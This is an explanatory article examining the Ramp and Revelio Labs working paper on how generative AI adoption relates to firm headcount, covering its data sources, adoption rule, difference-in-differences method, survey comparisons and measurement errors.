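# The Ramp and Revelio Labs study of AI adoption and employment

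## The study and the question it set out to answer

The Ramp and Revelio Labs study is a working paper on how a firm's headcount changes after it starts paying for generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked payments to AI vendors with employment records at 21,559 US firms. They called the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee "high-intensity" and the rest "low-intensity". Over the two years after adoption, headcount at high-intensity adopters averaged about 10% higher than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. At low-intensity adopters, headcount was an estimated 0.6% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

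The 10% describes a small part of the sample. Of the 21,559 firms, 15,926 never adopted AI in the period the data cover, 3,969 were low-intensity adopters and 1,664 were high-intensity adopters. The title of the launch post by Kharazian (2026), *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, is much broader, though the subtitle softens it with "no promises on your specific job". The title is about the whole economy, which a comparison between firms doesn't directly measure, since a firm can grow by taking customers from another one.

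### The authors and their employers

Ara Kharazian is lead economist at Ramp and previously led economic research at Square, another payments company. Ryan Stevens is Ramp's director of applied science, and Lisa Simon is chief economist at Revelio Labs. Ramp published the paper in its own working-paper series, which Kharazian maintains, according to EconPapers' *Ramp Economics Lab Working Papers* (2026). The paper did not have to pass journal peer review, though the authors thank several outside economists for comments, including Nick Bloom and Martha Gimbel.

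Ramp sells corporate cards, bill payment, expense management software, and tools for tracking and controlling what a business spends on AI. By October 2026 it had 85,000 business customers and a valuation of $60 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘More countries coming very soon’*. When Ramp (2026) announced a funding round in June, a few weeks before the study came out, its chief executive, Eric Glyman, described AI as a third kind of business spending alongside people and vendors, and called Ramp "the infrastructure for the third pillar". Ramp benefits when businesses spend more on AI, so a finding that heavy spenders grow is good for its sales. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, the letter presenting the results, Kharazian advises business owners who have tried AI and seen no gains to "keep at it", which fits that interest closely.

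Revelio Labs gathers public online profiles and job postings and turns them into data on who works where, in what role and at what level. Its *Company Overview* lists investors, corporate strategists, HR teams, academics and governments among its customers. In July 2026 it launched a monthly AI Labor Market Tracker. Revelio gains from public interest in AI and jobs, but it has less at stake than Ramp in the result, because it could probably have sold workforce data just as well if the study had found heavy job losses.

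None of this shows that the result is wrong, but Stevens, one of the study's authors, has also published evidence of AI replacing paid work. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens used Ramp data to study firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers. After the release of ChatGPT, those firms adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending, spending about three cents more on AI for each dollar less on freelancers. A count of a firm's employees would probably miss most of those freelancers, so its headcount could rise even as it replaced freelancers with AI.

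### Why theory does not settle whether AI cuts jobs

Some executives have already given an answer. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, cited AI as a reason for laying off 40% of its staff, an example that opens Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Economic theory is less definite. The usual starting point is to think of work as a collection of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. Working in this framework, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separated three effects of automation on the demand for workers:

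- The displacement effect: machines take over tasks that workers used to do.
- The productivity effect: production gets cheaper, output grows, and the firm needs more people for the tasks that machines have not taken over.
- The reinstatement effect: technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

A hypothetical company with 20 employees sells booking software to dentists. It buys an AI system that answers enough customer queries to do the work of three support staff. Displacement alone would reduce headcount to 17. But support now costs less, so the company cuts its price, signs up more dentists, and needs more salespeople, programmers and support staff. It also needs someone to check the AI system's answers, which is a new job.

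If the 17 remaining jobs grow in step with the number of customers, then customer growth of a fraction g brings headcount to 17 × (1 + g) + 1. That equals the old figure of 20 when g is 2/17, or about 12%. With 5% more customers the company has about 19 employees, and with 30% more it has about 23. The AI system and the three lost support jobs are the same in both cases, but customers respond differently to a cheaper product. The theory doesn't determine that response, so researchers have to measure it.

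The productivity effect can also be close to zero. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses "so-so automation", in which a machine is only marginally better than the worker it replaces. In the dentists' example, the price would then barely move and few new customers would come, so little would offset the job losses. Even large productivity gains don't have to create jobs, because an employer can use them to produce the same amount with fewer people. The economist Noah Smith makes this point on the blog Noahpinion, but argues that new tasks have so far roughly made up for the ones AI has taken over. Smith's example is software engineers, who write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what AI should write and checking the result.

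History does not give a fixed answer either. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up while the creation of new tasks and productivity growth had both weakened. The balance between these three effects changes, and generative AI could push it either way. Kharazian and colleagues call the theoretical prediction "ambiguous". The paper does not settle why heavy adopters grow, but Kharazian guesses that a version of the productivity effect is responsible. On this account, AI lowers the fixed cost of building software or handling paperwork, so a small firm can take on things it could not afford before.

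### AI exposure and AI adoption

Most earlier studies could not examine this question directly because they lacked data on which employers were using AI. They used AI exposure instead, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform, whether or not any employer uses it. The Ramp and Revelio study measures AI adoption by individual firms. It defines a firm as adopting AI when the firm begins paying AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row.

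To build an exposure score, researchers take a list of each occupation's tasks, usually from the US government database O*NET, and judge which of them a language model could help with. Eloundou and colleagues produced a widely used set of scores by having GPT-4 rate the tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes three ways of adding up such ratings: counting only the tasks a language model can affect directly, also counting those for which the model needs additional software, or counting those extra tasks at half weight. An occupation with ten tasks, four directly exposed and two that need extra software, would score 40%, 60% or 50% respectively.

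One known problem with the scores is that they differ between measures. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of seven measures in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. The scores also far exceed actual use. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found meaningful use of its model Claude in 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory do 94% of them.

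Exposure scores have a more basic limitation when the question is about employers. If two accounting firms have identical staff but only one pays for AI tools, both have the same exposure, so the scores can't help show what the tools did to hiring. Researchers can compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, but those occupations also differ in other ways. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs as rival explanations for the same employment patterns.

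Researchers still used exposure because they had little data on which firms had adopted AI. Official labour statistics are organised by occupation and industry, and firms pay for generative AI through software subscriptions and usage fees, which are much harder to identify in standard data than the purchase of a new machine. A well-known Stanford study of payroll records, which found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, listed the lack of firm-level adoption data as a main limitation. Ramp's payment records provide this data for Ramp's own customers.

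In Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), Simon says that demand for occupations highly exposed to AI is falling while companies that adopt AI are adding staff. Both can be true, since firms everywhere could hire fewer copywriters while the firms that use AI most add salespeople faster than other firms.

### Difference-in-differences, log points and standard errors

Adoption data are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI. In the year before adoption, the median adopter in the study had grown its headcount by 6.0%, against 1.6% for the median firm that never adopted. A plain comparison of the two groups would overstate AI's effect because it would include growth that would have happened anyway.

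The study deals with this through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The simplest case needs two firms and four numbers. These are invented:

| | Headcount before | Headcount after | Growth | Change in log headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, which adopts AI | 100 | 121 | 21% | 0.191 |
| Firm B, which has not adopted yet | 200 | 220 | 10% | 0.095 |

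Difference-in-differences uses firm B's growth as a stand-in for how firm A would have grown without AI. If firm A had also grown 10%, it would have reached 110 employees. It has 121, which is 10% more, so the estimated effect of AI is 10%. The adopter seems small if we compare only the "after" column, and AI seems to have brought 21% growth if we look only at firm A.

The stand-in works only if both firms would have grown at the same rate without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The method removes fixed differences between the firms, such as firm B being twice as big, and the effects of anything that hits both equally, such as a recession. It can't remove the effects of something that happens only to firm A at about the time it adopts AI. If firm A raised money from investors that spring and spent some of it on AI and some on new staff, those hires would show up in the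 estimate as an effect of AI.

The study's result is a gap between adopters and a comparison group, so an estimate of 10% also doesn't mean that the adopter grew by 10%. If firm A had shrunk from 100 employees to 99 while firm B shrank from 200 to 180, the estimate would again be 10%, because firm A's 99 employees would be 10% more than the 90 it would have had if it had shrunk at firm B's rate. The common summary that adopters "grew 10%" leaves out this comparison.

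The last column of the table is in log points, the unit the study uses for its estimates. A log point is a difference of one in the natural logarithm of headcount. Logarithms allow growth rates to be compared by subtraction. For example, 0.191 minus 0.095 is about 0.095, allowing for rounding, which corresponds to exactly 10%. Logarithms also put firms of different sizes on the same scale, so going from 10 employees to 11 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 1,100. This suits a question about the typical firm, but one can infer little about the number of jobs from the average alone.

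A log-point estimate of x corresponds to a proportional change of e^x − 1, where e is about 2.718. For high-intensity adopters the estimate is 0.097, and e^0.097 − 1 is 0.102, or 10.2%. The entry-level estimate of 0.113 becomes 12.0%. Log points and percentages are close for small values, but the gap widens as the values grow, so 0.45 log points is about 57%.

Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if chance had produced a different set of firms. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and by convention the estimate is statistically significant if that interval excludes zero. For high-intensity adopters, the standard error is 0.022 and the interval is about 0.054 to 0.140 log points, or roughly 5.5% to 15%. For low-intensity adopters, the estimate is −0.006 with a standard error of 0.016,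 and the interval is about −3.7% to +2.6%. "No significant change" is therefore consistent with a small loss or a small gain, though a gain close to 10% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Standard errors account only for chance. If firms that spend heavily on AI would have grown faster than the comparison firms anyway, the estimate would be too high, and adding more firms of the same kind would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias.

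## Measuring AI adoption from company payments

To compare adopters with other firms, Kharazian and colleagues used payments to work out when each firm adopted AI and how heavily it used AI afterwards. Ramp can see the date, amount and recipient of each card payment a customer makes and each invoice it pays through Ramp. Invoices account for most of the money. Ramp also collects an itemized receipt or bill for each transaction, which matters because many vendors sell other products besides AI. A payment to Google, for example, could be for advertising, cloud storage or an AI model.

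The authors add up each firm's AI payments by month. They count spending on:

- large language models, such as subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude
- coding agents, which write and edit software
- API tokens, the units in which AI companies charge when a customer's own software sends text to a model and gets text back
- GPU cloud, meaning rented time on the chips that run AI models, and services that host and run models for customers
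- AI image and video generators
- AI search and research software

Some of these purchases help employees do their work, and others go into what a company sells. A startup that rents chips to run its own chatbot would look like a heavy AI user even if its staff rarely used AI. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of spending, so its high-intensity group probably includes some firms whose product is AI.

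### The adoption rule and AI spending per employee

The study counts a firm as an AI adopter if it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and treats the first of those months as the adoption month. The firm remains an adopter from that month on, even if it later stops paying. The rule excludes one-off experiments, such as an employee trying a $20 subscription for a month.

The authors then measure how intensively the firm adopted:

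AI spending per employee = (AI spending in the adoption month and the two months after it) ÷ (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

Suppose a design agency has 25 employees from January to April and makes these payments:

| Month | AI spending | At least $100? |
|---|---|---|
| January | $60 | No |
| February | $130 | Yes |
| March | $120 | Yes |
| April | $85 | No |
| May | $150 | Yes |
| June | $300 | Yes |
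| July | $450 | Yes |
| August | $90 | No |

February and March pass the test but April fails it, so the agency has not yet adopted AI. The adoption month is May, which starts the first run of three passing months. The agency spent $900 from May to July. The formula uses April's headcount of 25, so this is $900 ÷ (3 × 25) = $12 per employee per month, even if the agency hired five people in June. The $90 bill in August does not affect these results, because the agency is already an adopter.

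The result can be sensitive to small payments. If the agency had spent $100 in April instead of $85, its adoption month would have been February, three months earlier. Its AI spending per employee would have been $350 ÷ 75, or about $4.67, which is less than half the original figure. Errors like this should partly average out over thousands of firms, but they make the label on any single firm fairly rough.

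In their first three months, low-intensity adopters spent an average of $2.78 per employee per month, and high-intensity adopters spent $33.67. The paper doesn't give the cut-off between the groups, so it is unclear which group the agency would fall into at $12 per employee. With 25 employees, the agency would have to spend about $842 a month to match the high-intensity average. Matching the low-intensity average would take about $70 a month, which is below the $100 needed to count as an adopter.

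The $100 rule sets a higher minimum intensity for smaller firms. A firm with 200 employees can qualify by spending 50 cents per employee, while a firm with five, the smallest size in the sample, needs to spend $20. High-intensity adopters average 27 employees, compared with 193 at low-intensity adopters, partly because small firms that spent very little on AI per employee mostly never counted as adopters.

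The authors also tried total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors, among other measures. They give three reasons for choosing spending per employee over the first three months:

- It correlated closely with the purchase of more complex products, such as coding agents and API access, as opposed to chat subscriptions.
- It relies only on spending close to the time of adoption, and this early spending correlated closely with spending two years later.
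- Headcount from before adoption can't reflect hiring that came afterwards, and dividing by it makes firms of different sizes comparable.

The third reason matters most for a study of headcount. If the study had divided by later headcount, hiring many people would have made a firm look less intensive, so the outcome would have affected how firms were grouped. The first two reasons rest on correlations that the paper describes as close but doesn't quantify. The paper also doesn't show the headcount results under the other measures, so readers can't check how much the 10% depends on the choice of measure.

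In the letter presenting the results, Kharazian concedes that the top third is "not necessarily the ideal way to describe great AI adoption". The aim was to capture firms that pay for several models and use the most advanced products. Ramp also points out in the letter that about $30 per employee per month is not much money. It could pay for a chat subscription for each employee, or for a few programmers' coding agents at a firm where nobody else uses AI, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

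### What payments miss

Ramp's data include AI use only when a firm pays for it through Ramp. When Ramp launched its AI Index, a monthly estimate of how many of its customers pay for AI, it acknowledged that the data leave out free tools and employees' personal accounts (Ramp, 2025). The data probably miss a lot of AI use. Using a Census Bureau survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. They concluded that workers sometimes use AI without their employer formally adopting it.

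AI that comes bundled with other software is also hard to detect from payments. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian put Google's share at 4.3% of businesses in December 2025, but warned that this probably missed many that used its Gemini model at no extra charge through Google Workspace, its office software. A firm that pays OpenAI from an ordinary bank account or a card from another provider doesn't show up either. If it later moves that bill to Ramp, it will look as if it has only just adopted AI. To guard against this, the authors require at least three months between when a firm qualifies as an active Ramp customer and its adoption month. This should catch many such cases, but not a firm that moves its bills over gradually.

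Because of these gaps, some of the study's comparison firms were already using AI. If AI raises headcount, this hidden use would also raise it at the comparison firms, and the study would understate the effect. I expect the error from free accounts to be small, since they mostly involve light use and low-intensity adopters showed no significant change in headcount. Firms that spend heavily on AI outside Ramp could matter more, but there is no good estimate of their number.

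Payments can also overstate use, because a firm may buy subscriptions that hardly anyone uses. Spending is better evidence of a firm's commitment to AI than a survey answer, but it is only a proxy for what employees do with AI.

### Why estimates of AI adoption range from 17% to 78%

Kharazian and colleagues compare their data with two kinds of survey. The Census Bureau asks a large, nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks, and U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) summarizes the results. The other surveys question senior executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, combined four of these, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The estimates are far apart:

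| Source | Whose AI use | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms, each counted equally | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US customers, each counted equally | December 2025 | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
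| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms | November 2025 | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from weighting. If nine firms have five employees each and no AI, and a tenth has 255 employees and uses AI, then only 10% of the firms use AI, but 85% of the employees work at a firm that does. The 78% in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, is weighted by employment in this way, although people often quote it as a share of firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms, but they employ 56% of workers and have the highest rate of AI adoption. The comparable Census figure is therefore 32%, and using it removes about a quarter of the gap.

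The surveys also cover different technologies. The executives chose from a list that included machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as language models. Allen gives an employment-weighted US rate of 54% for language models alone. That narrower measure is a closer match for the Ramp and Revelio study, which is about generative AI.

The Census Bureau asks businesses one general question about their AI use in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and some respondents said no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% after the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions". The new question may still miss a lot of AI use. European statisticians ask about eight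 specific technologies, and the St. Louis Fed economists used the European results to predict that about 34% of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the rate the Census Bureau found.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that chief executives and finance chiefs know more about their firms' AI use than the people who usually fill in the Census survey, about 10% of whom answered "do not know". Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that they use AI, but there isn't much evidence on how much this affects their answers.

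Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of all US businesses that use AI, and this seems right. It has the broadest sample, and its main remaining weakness is its wording. Kharazian and colleagues don't claim to measure that share. They chose Ramp's data because it shows when each firm began paying for AI and how much it paid, which the surveys don't.

Ramp has been less cautious elsewhere. For about a year, Kharazian argued that the Census Bureau was badly undercounting AI adoption. The bureau's estimate jumped after the change in wording, which supports part of that criticism, but a large gap remained. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put Ramp's estimate at 50.4% and the government's at 18.9%, and acknowledged that Ramp's customers were more "tech-forward" than typical businesses.

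Software startups make up less than 10% of Ramp's active customers. But Ramp's customers adopt AI more than other firms of the same size or in the same sector. In September 2026, half of the small businesses on Ramp paid for AI, according to the Ramp AI Index. In the Census data that Willison (2026) charted in the autumn in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the adoption rate was 40.7% even among firms with at least 250 employees. About half of the retailers on Ramp paid for AI, compared with around 14% of retailers in the Census survey in May. Reweighting Ramp's data by firm size and sector would therefore close only part of the gap with the Census data.

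The index covers only businesses on Ramp, but it is easy to misread as covering all businesses. On 19 October 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* announced that FRED, the bank's public database of economic statistics, had added 14 of Ramp's series. The announcement's summary says the index shows that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. In the Census survey that ended on 4 October, the rate for all US businesses was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The St. Louis Fed does warn that the series leave out free tools, AI features inside other software and how intensively firms use AI.

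About 26% of the firms in the study's sample are adopters, a much lower share than in the index, even though both use Ramp's data. The index counts any AI payment in a month, while the study requires $100 a month for three months. The study also drops firms that adopted AI before Ramp had enough history on them, which removes many of the earliest adopters. The 26% therefore reflects the study's sampling rules and definition of adoption, and is not an estimate of how common AI is.

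### How far spending has moved since the study

The study's firms adopted AI between late 2022 and the end of 2025, and businesses now spend much more on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the November update of the AI Index, reports that the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October. The median was $801 among the top 10% of firms by spending per employee and about $10,200 among the top 1%.

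These figures aren't directly comparable with the study's $2.78 and $33.67. The categories of AI spending are much the same, because the authors used the index's method to identify AI purchases. TechInformed (2026) lists language model and coding-agent subscriptions, API tokens and GPU cloud among the spending in Ramp's summer report. But there are several other differences:

| | Study | AI Index |
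|---|---|---|
| Firms | Those that meet the adoption rule | All with any AI payment in the month |
| Period | First three months after adoption | The latest month, however long ago the firm adopted |
| Employees | Headcount in the month before adoption | Ramp's matched employee count |
| Summary figure | Average within each group | Median within each group |

Including firms that pay less than $100 a month lowers the index's median, while including firms that have used AI for years probably raises it.

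Low-intensity adopters make up 70% of the study's adopters and spent an average of $2.78 per employee in their first months, so the median adopter must have spent less than $10. As a rough comparison, the median firm paying for AI in October 2026 spent at least 1.6 times as much per employee as the study's median adopter, but still only about half the $33.67 average of the study's high-intensity group.

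The index also allows a cleaner comparison with its own earlier figures. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* first reported spending per employee earlier in 2026, with a median of $11.38, $611 for the top tenth and about $7,450 for the top hundredth. By October, these figures had risen by 43%, 31% and 37% respectively.

The top tenth of spenders now spend about 24 times what the study's high-intensity adopters averaged in their first three months, and the top hundredth spend about 300 times as much. Spending by those adopters later rose, but by Kharazian's account it did not reach thousands of dollars per employee. The study therefore offers little evidence of how headcount changes when a firm spends $10,000 per employee per month. That amount is comparable to many salaries, which gives a firm a much stronger reason to ask whether AI could replace some of its staff.

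A survey of executives suggests that Ramp's median of $16.32 per employee per month is close to the median for US firms generally. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, found that more than half of the firms they surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or about $17 a month. The average was much higher, at $2,068 for the year, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. The Ramp and survey figures are close partly by coincidence, since the executives also counted hardware, training and IT support, and some of their firms spent nothing on AI. But in both sources, the typical firm spends about as much per employee as a cheap software subscription costs, and a small minority spends many times more.

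## Counting employees from online profiles and linking the two records

Ramp's payment records show when a firm adopted AI and how much it spent, but they contain nothing about its staff. For headcount, Kharazian and colleagues used estimates that Revelio Labs builds from public profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites. These estimates are less accurate than payroll records, but they cover thousands of small private firms that publish no staff numbers.

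### From profiles to monthly headcount

A profile usually lists a person's employers and job titles, with each job's start and end dates. If a designer's profile shows a job at an agency from March 2023 to June 2024, Revelio can include that designer in the agency's headcount for those months, even if it first collected the profile in 2025. Adding up these job histories gives a headcount for each firm in each month.

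The raw profiles need a lot of cleaning first. According to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), the company:

- removes fake accounts, which it detects from signs such as very frequent job changes or numbers in a name
- merges duplicate profiles of the same person
- links different names for the same employer, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America"
- corrects recent months for people who haven't updated their profiles yet
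- weights each profile to make up for workers who don't have one

People can take months to update a profile after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off. Revelio also revisits each profile only from time to time. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) puts the median gap between visits at 58 days. Lisa Simon co-wrote both that paper and the Ramp and Revelio study. To correct for these delays, Revelio compares old snapshots of its data with later ones to learn how many moves were missing at first. In a simplified example, if only 70% of departures usually show up within a month and the latest month shows seven, Revelio would estimate that there were really ten.

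The weights account for people who have no profile. Revelio's national statistics use about 104 million profiles, or 65% of the US workforce, and office workers are much more likely to have one than manual workers. Revelio estimates the chance that a worker in a given occupation and place has a profile, then divides the number of profiles by it. In the company's example, engineers in California have a 90% chance, so each profile counts as 1.1 workers, while nurses in Vermont have a 25% chance, so each counts as four. Revelio also adjusts by sector, and by company where it can compare its count with an outside figure, such as the headcount in a listed firm's annual report.

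This works well for large groups but can make a small firm's count swing too much. If Revelio finds nine engineers and one nurse at a health-software company, the estimated headcount, using the chances given above, is 9 ÷ 0.9 + 1 ÷ 0.25 = 14. If the nurse leaves, the estimate falls to 10, a drop of 29%, although only one person has gone. The average high-intensity adopter has 27 employees, so a 10% difference in headcount is fewer than three people. Errors like this should mostly cancel out across 1,664 firms, but they make any single firm's headcount unreliable.

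Revelio Labs' counts include contingent workers, such as contractors, whom annual reports leave out, according to its *FAQs*. When one company buys another, Revelio by default also adds the acquired staff to the buyer's headcount for earlier years. Amazon's figures, for example, include Whole Foods from 2008, although Amazon bought it in 2017. This helps the study, because an adopter that bought a competitor would otherwise seem to have hired all of the competitor's staff at once.

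### How the counts compare with other records

A constant undercount would not distort the study's estimates. If Revelio finds 80% of a firm's staff in every month, growth from 100 employees to 110 shows up as growth from 80 to 88, which is still 10%. Errors would distort the estimates only if they changed over time, and changed differently at adopters than at comparison firms.

Most checks of Revelio's data use national totals. Revelio compared its monthly job changes with those from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers and found a strong correlation, which its methodology document gives as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* found a slightly lower correlation, 0.69, for 2022 to 2025. Revelio had the direction right in about 90% of months but came within 25% of the official number in only 23%, compared with 46% for the payroll processor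 ADP.

Revelio's data match the official figures better on longer trends. *Revelio and BLS employment data both show sharp slowdown in job growth* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, charts three-month averages of job growth from both sources. Both averages fell from more than 400,000 new jobs a month in spring 2021 to slightly below zero in October 2025, but they sometimes differed widely in between. In January 2025, the average was 232,000 in Revelio's data and 75,000 in the official figures.

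Some of the agreement arises because Revelio uses the bureau's employment statistics to set its weights. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) makes a similar point about private job statistics in general. When the government shutdown of autumn 2025 halted the official releases, Revelio estimated that the economy had gained 60,000 jobs in September, while ADP estimated a loss of 32,000. Kharazian and colleagues write that Revelio's data closely track benchmark statistics, but the only benchmark they name is RPLS, which Revelio produces from the same profiles.

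A national total can also be right when the counts for individual firms are wrong, so checking individual firms is more useful here. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses Revelio's data to study firms that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. It compares Revelio's headcounts with those in the annual reports of the roughly 1,000 firms in its sample that file them. The correlation was 0.76 for firm size and 0.58 for year-to-year growth, so Revelio's figures account for about a third (0.58 squared) of the variation in reported growth.

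That leaves a lot of noise, even allowing for the two sources' different definitions of an employee. Noise in headcount that is unrelated to AI adoption widens the study's standard errors but does not push the estimate up or down. Raymond and Dillon found some sign that the noise is related to adoption, since the correlation for growth was 0.59 at firms that later adopted Copilot and 0.46 at the others. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with never-adopters than for the study's main comparison, in which both groups eventually adopt.

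The check also covers very different firms. Those in the Copilot study had about 8,300 employees on average, and Revelio partly calibrates its counts to annual reports of the same kind. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for private firms with 27 employees, where the Ramp and Revelio study found its effect.

### Errors that could affect the result

The most worrying error for a study of AI and jobs is that online profiles show departures less reliably than arrivals. People tend to announce a new job, but someone who has lost one may leave the old entry open for months. Revelio Labs acknowledges that its data are less likely to record exits into unemployment, retirement or gig work. If a firm with 100 employees laid off ten and five of them left their profiles unchanged, Revelio would count 95 employees instead of 90 before any correction. Layoffs at firms that adopted AI would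 then look smaller than they were.

The authors limited this problem by ending the data in February 2026, four months before they published. Late updates also affect adopters and comparison firms in the same calendar months, so much of the error should cancel out. Some error would remain if the two groups' former staff update their profiles at different speeds, and the paper doesn't test for this.

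A temporary undercount just before adoption could distort the results more, because the study divides AI spending by that month's headcount and also measures growth from it. The design agency in the earlier example had 25 employees in the month before it adopted AI and then spent $900 in three months, or $12 per employee per month. If Revelio had found only 20 of the 25, the figure would have been $15, and the agency would have been more likely to be classed as high-intensity. Once the count recovered to 25, the agency would also seem to have grown by 25% without hiring anyone. Such undercounts are probably uncommon, because Revelio can fill in past months when people add the dates of their jobs, but they would inflate the result for high-intensity adopters in particular.

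Raymond and Dillon note that professional profiles over-represent younger people overall. But someone in a first job may not have created a profile yet. Revelio's published weights adjust for occupation, place and sector, but not age. If a firm stopped hiring school-leavers who rarely use LinkedIn, its estimated headcount might hardly change.

People also edit past jobs on their profiles. Bloom and colleagues found that about one in five US users with at least 100 connections had changed the title or description of a job at least two months after leaving it. The rate was 38% among users under 30, and nearly a third in technology and information. These edits don't affect headcount, since the person still worked there, but they could change how Revelio classifies the job. If many people changed an old "junior analyst" job to "analyst", the data would understate how many junior staff firms used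 to have and overstate later growth in junior jobs.

### Matching firms and choosing the sample

The study matched Ramp customers to Revelio companies by web domain. For example, it paired a Ramp customer whose domain is example.com with the Revelio company that has the same domain. Large groups often have several entities on one domain, and in those cases the study chose the one with the most similar name and size. It then limited each Ramp customer to at most one Revelio company, and each Revelio company to at most one Ramp customer.

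Matching by domain should be more reliable than matching by name. Raymond and Dillon audited 100 matches that Revelio's algorithm had made by name and found that 17 were wrong. Kharazian and colleagues don't report an error rate for their own matches, or how many Ramp customers they failed to match. A wrong match usually pairs one firm's AI spending with the headcount of an unrelated firm, which would pull the estimated effect towards zero. A subtler mistake, matching a parent company's AI bill to a small subsidiary, would make the subsidiary's spending per employee look very high.

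The matched firms then had to pass several filters:

- **Ramp history:** the firm must have spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp for six months in a row.
- **Current activity:** after that, the study uses only months in which the firm spent at least $5,000 and had an estimated headcount of at least five.
- **Time before adoption:** an adopter's first month of AI adoption must come at least three months after it passed the Ramp history test.
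- **Time after adoption:** the data must include the first three months of AI spending, which determine the firm's intensity group.

The design agency adopted AI in May. To be included in the study as an adopter, it would have to pass the history test by February, having spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp since the previous September. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026, but few firms appear throughout. On average, the data cover low-intensity adopters for 14.7 months after adoption and high-intensity adopters for 13.4 months.

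The second filter removes firms that shrink from six employees to four, go bankrupt, or cut their Ramp spending below $5,000. If heavy AI spending made some firms grow and others fail, the estimate would include the growth but not the failures. The paper doesn't report how many firms leave the sample this way.

### Which firms adopted AI

The final sample has 21,559 firms. The paper measures adopters in the month before they adopted AI and never-adopters in December 2024:

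| | Never-adopters | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Mean headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Mean number of engineers | 20.6 | 52.8 | 7.7 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Mean estimated salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |

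Adopters as a whole are larger than never-adopters, with an average of 144 employees against 104, yet high-intensity adopters are much smaller than both. The overall average is high because low-intensity adopters are more than twice as numerous and about seven times as big:

(3,969 × 193.4 + 1,664 × 26.7) ÷ 5,633 ≈ 144

High-intensity adopters account for 30% of the adopting firms but only about 5% of those firms' employees. The study's descriptions of "AI adopters" therefore mostly describe low-intensity adopters, while its headline result comes from high-intensity adopters, which are much smaller firms.

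Most firms in each group are also smaller than the group's average, because a minority of large firms raises it. The median never-adopter has 27 employees and the median adopter has 47.

Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI. The rate rises from 14.3% among firms with fewer than ten employees to 23.8% among those with 10 to 49, and peaks at 41.5% among those with 250 to 999. These rates come from the paper's chart, but its text gives slightly different ones without explanation, including 12% for the smallest firms and 41–43% for those above 250. Part of the pattern follows from the adoption rule, since one team's subscriptions can take a firm of 500 people past the threshold of $100 a month.

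Sector matters at least as much for adoption. By December 2025, 53.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes many software, internet and media companies, had adopted AI. The rate was 43.6% in finance and insurance and 36.0% in professional, scientific and technical services, but only 15.1% in construction and 11.5% in hotels and restaurants.

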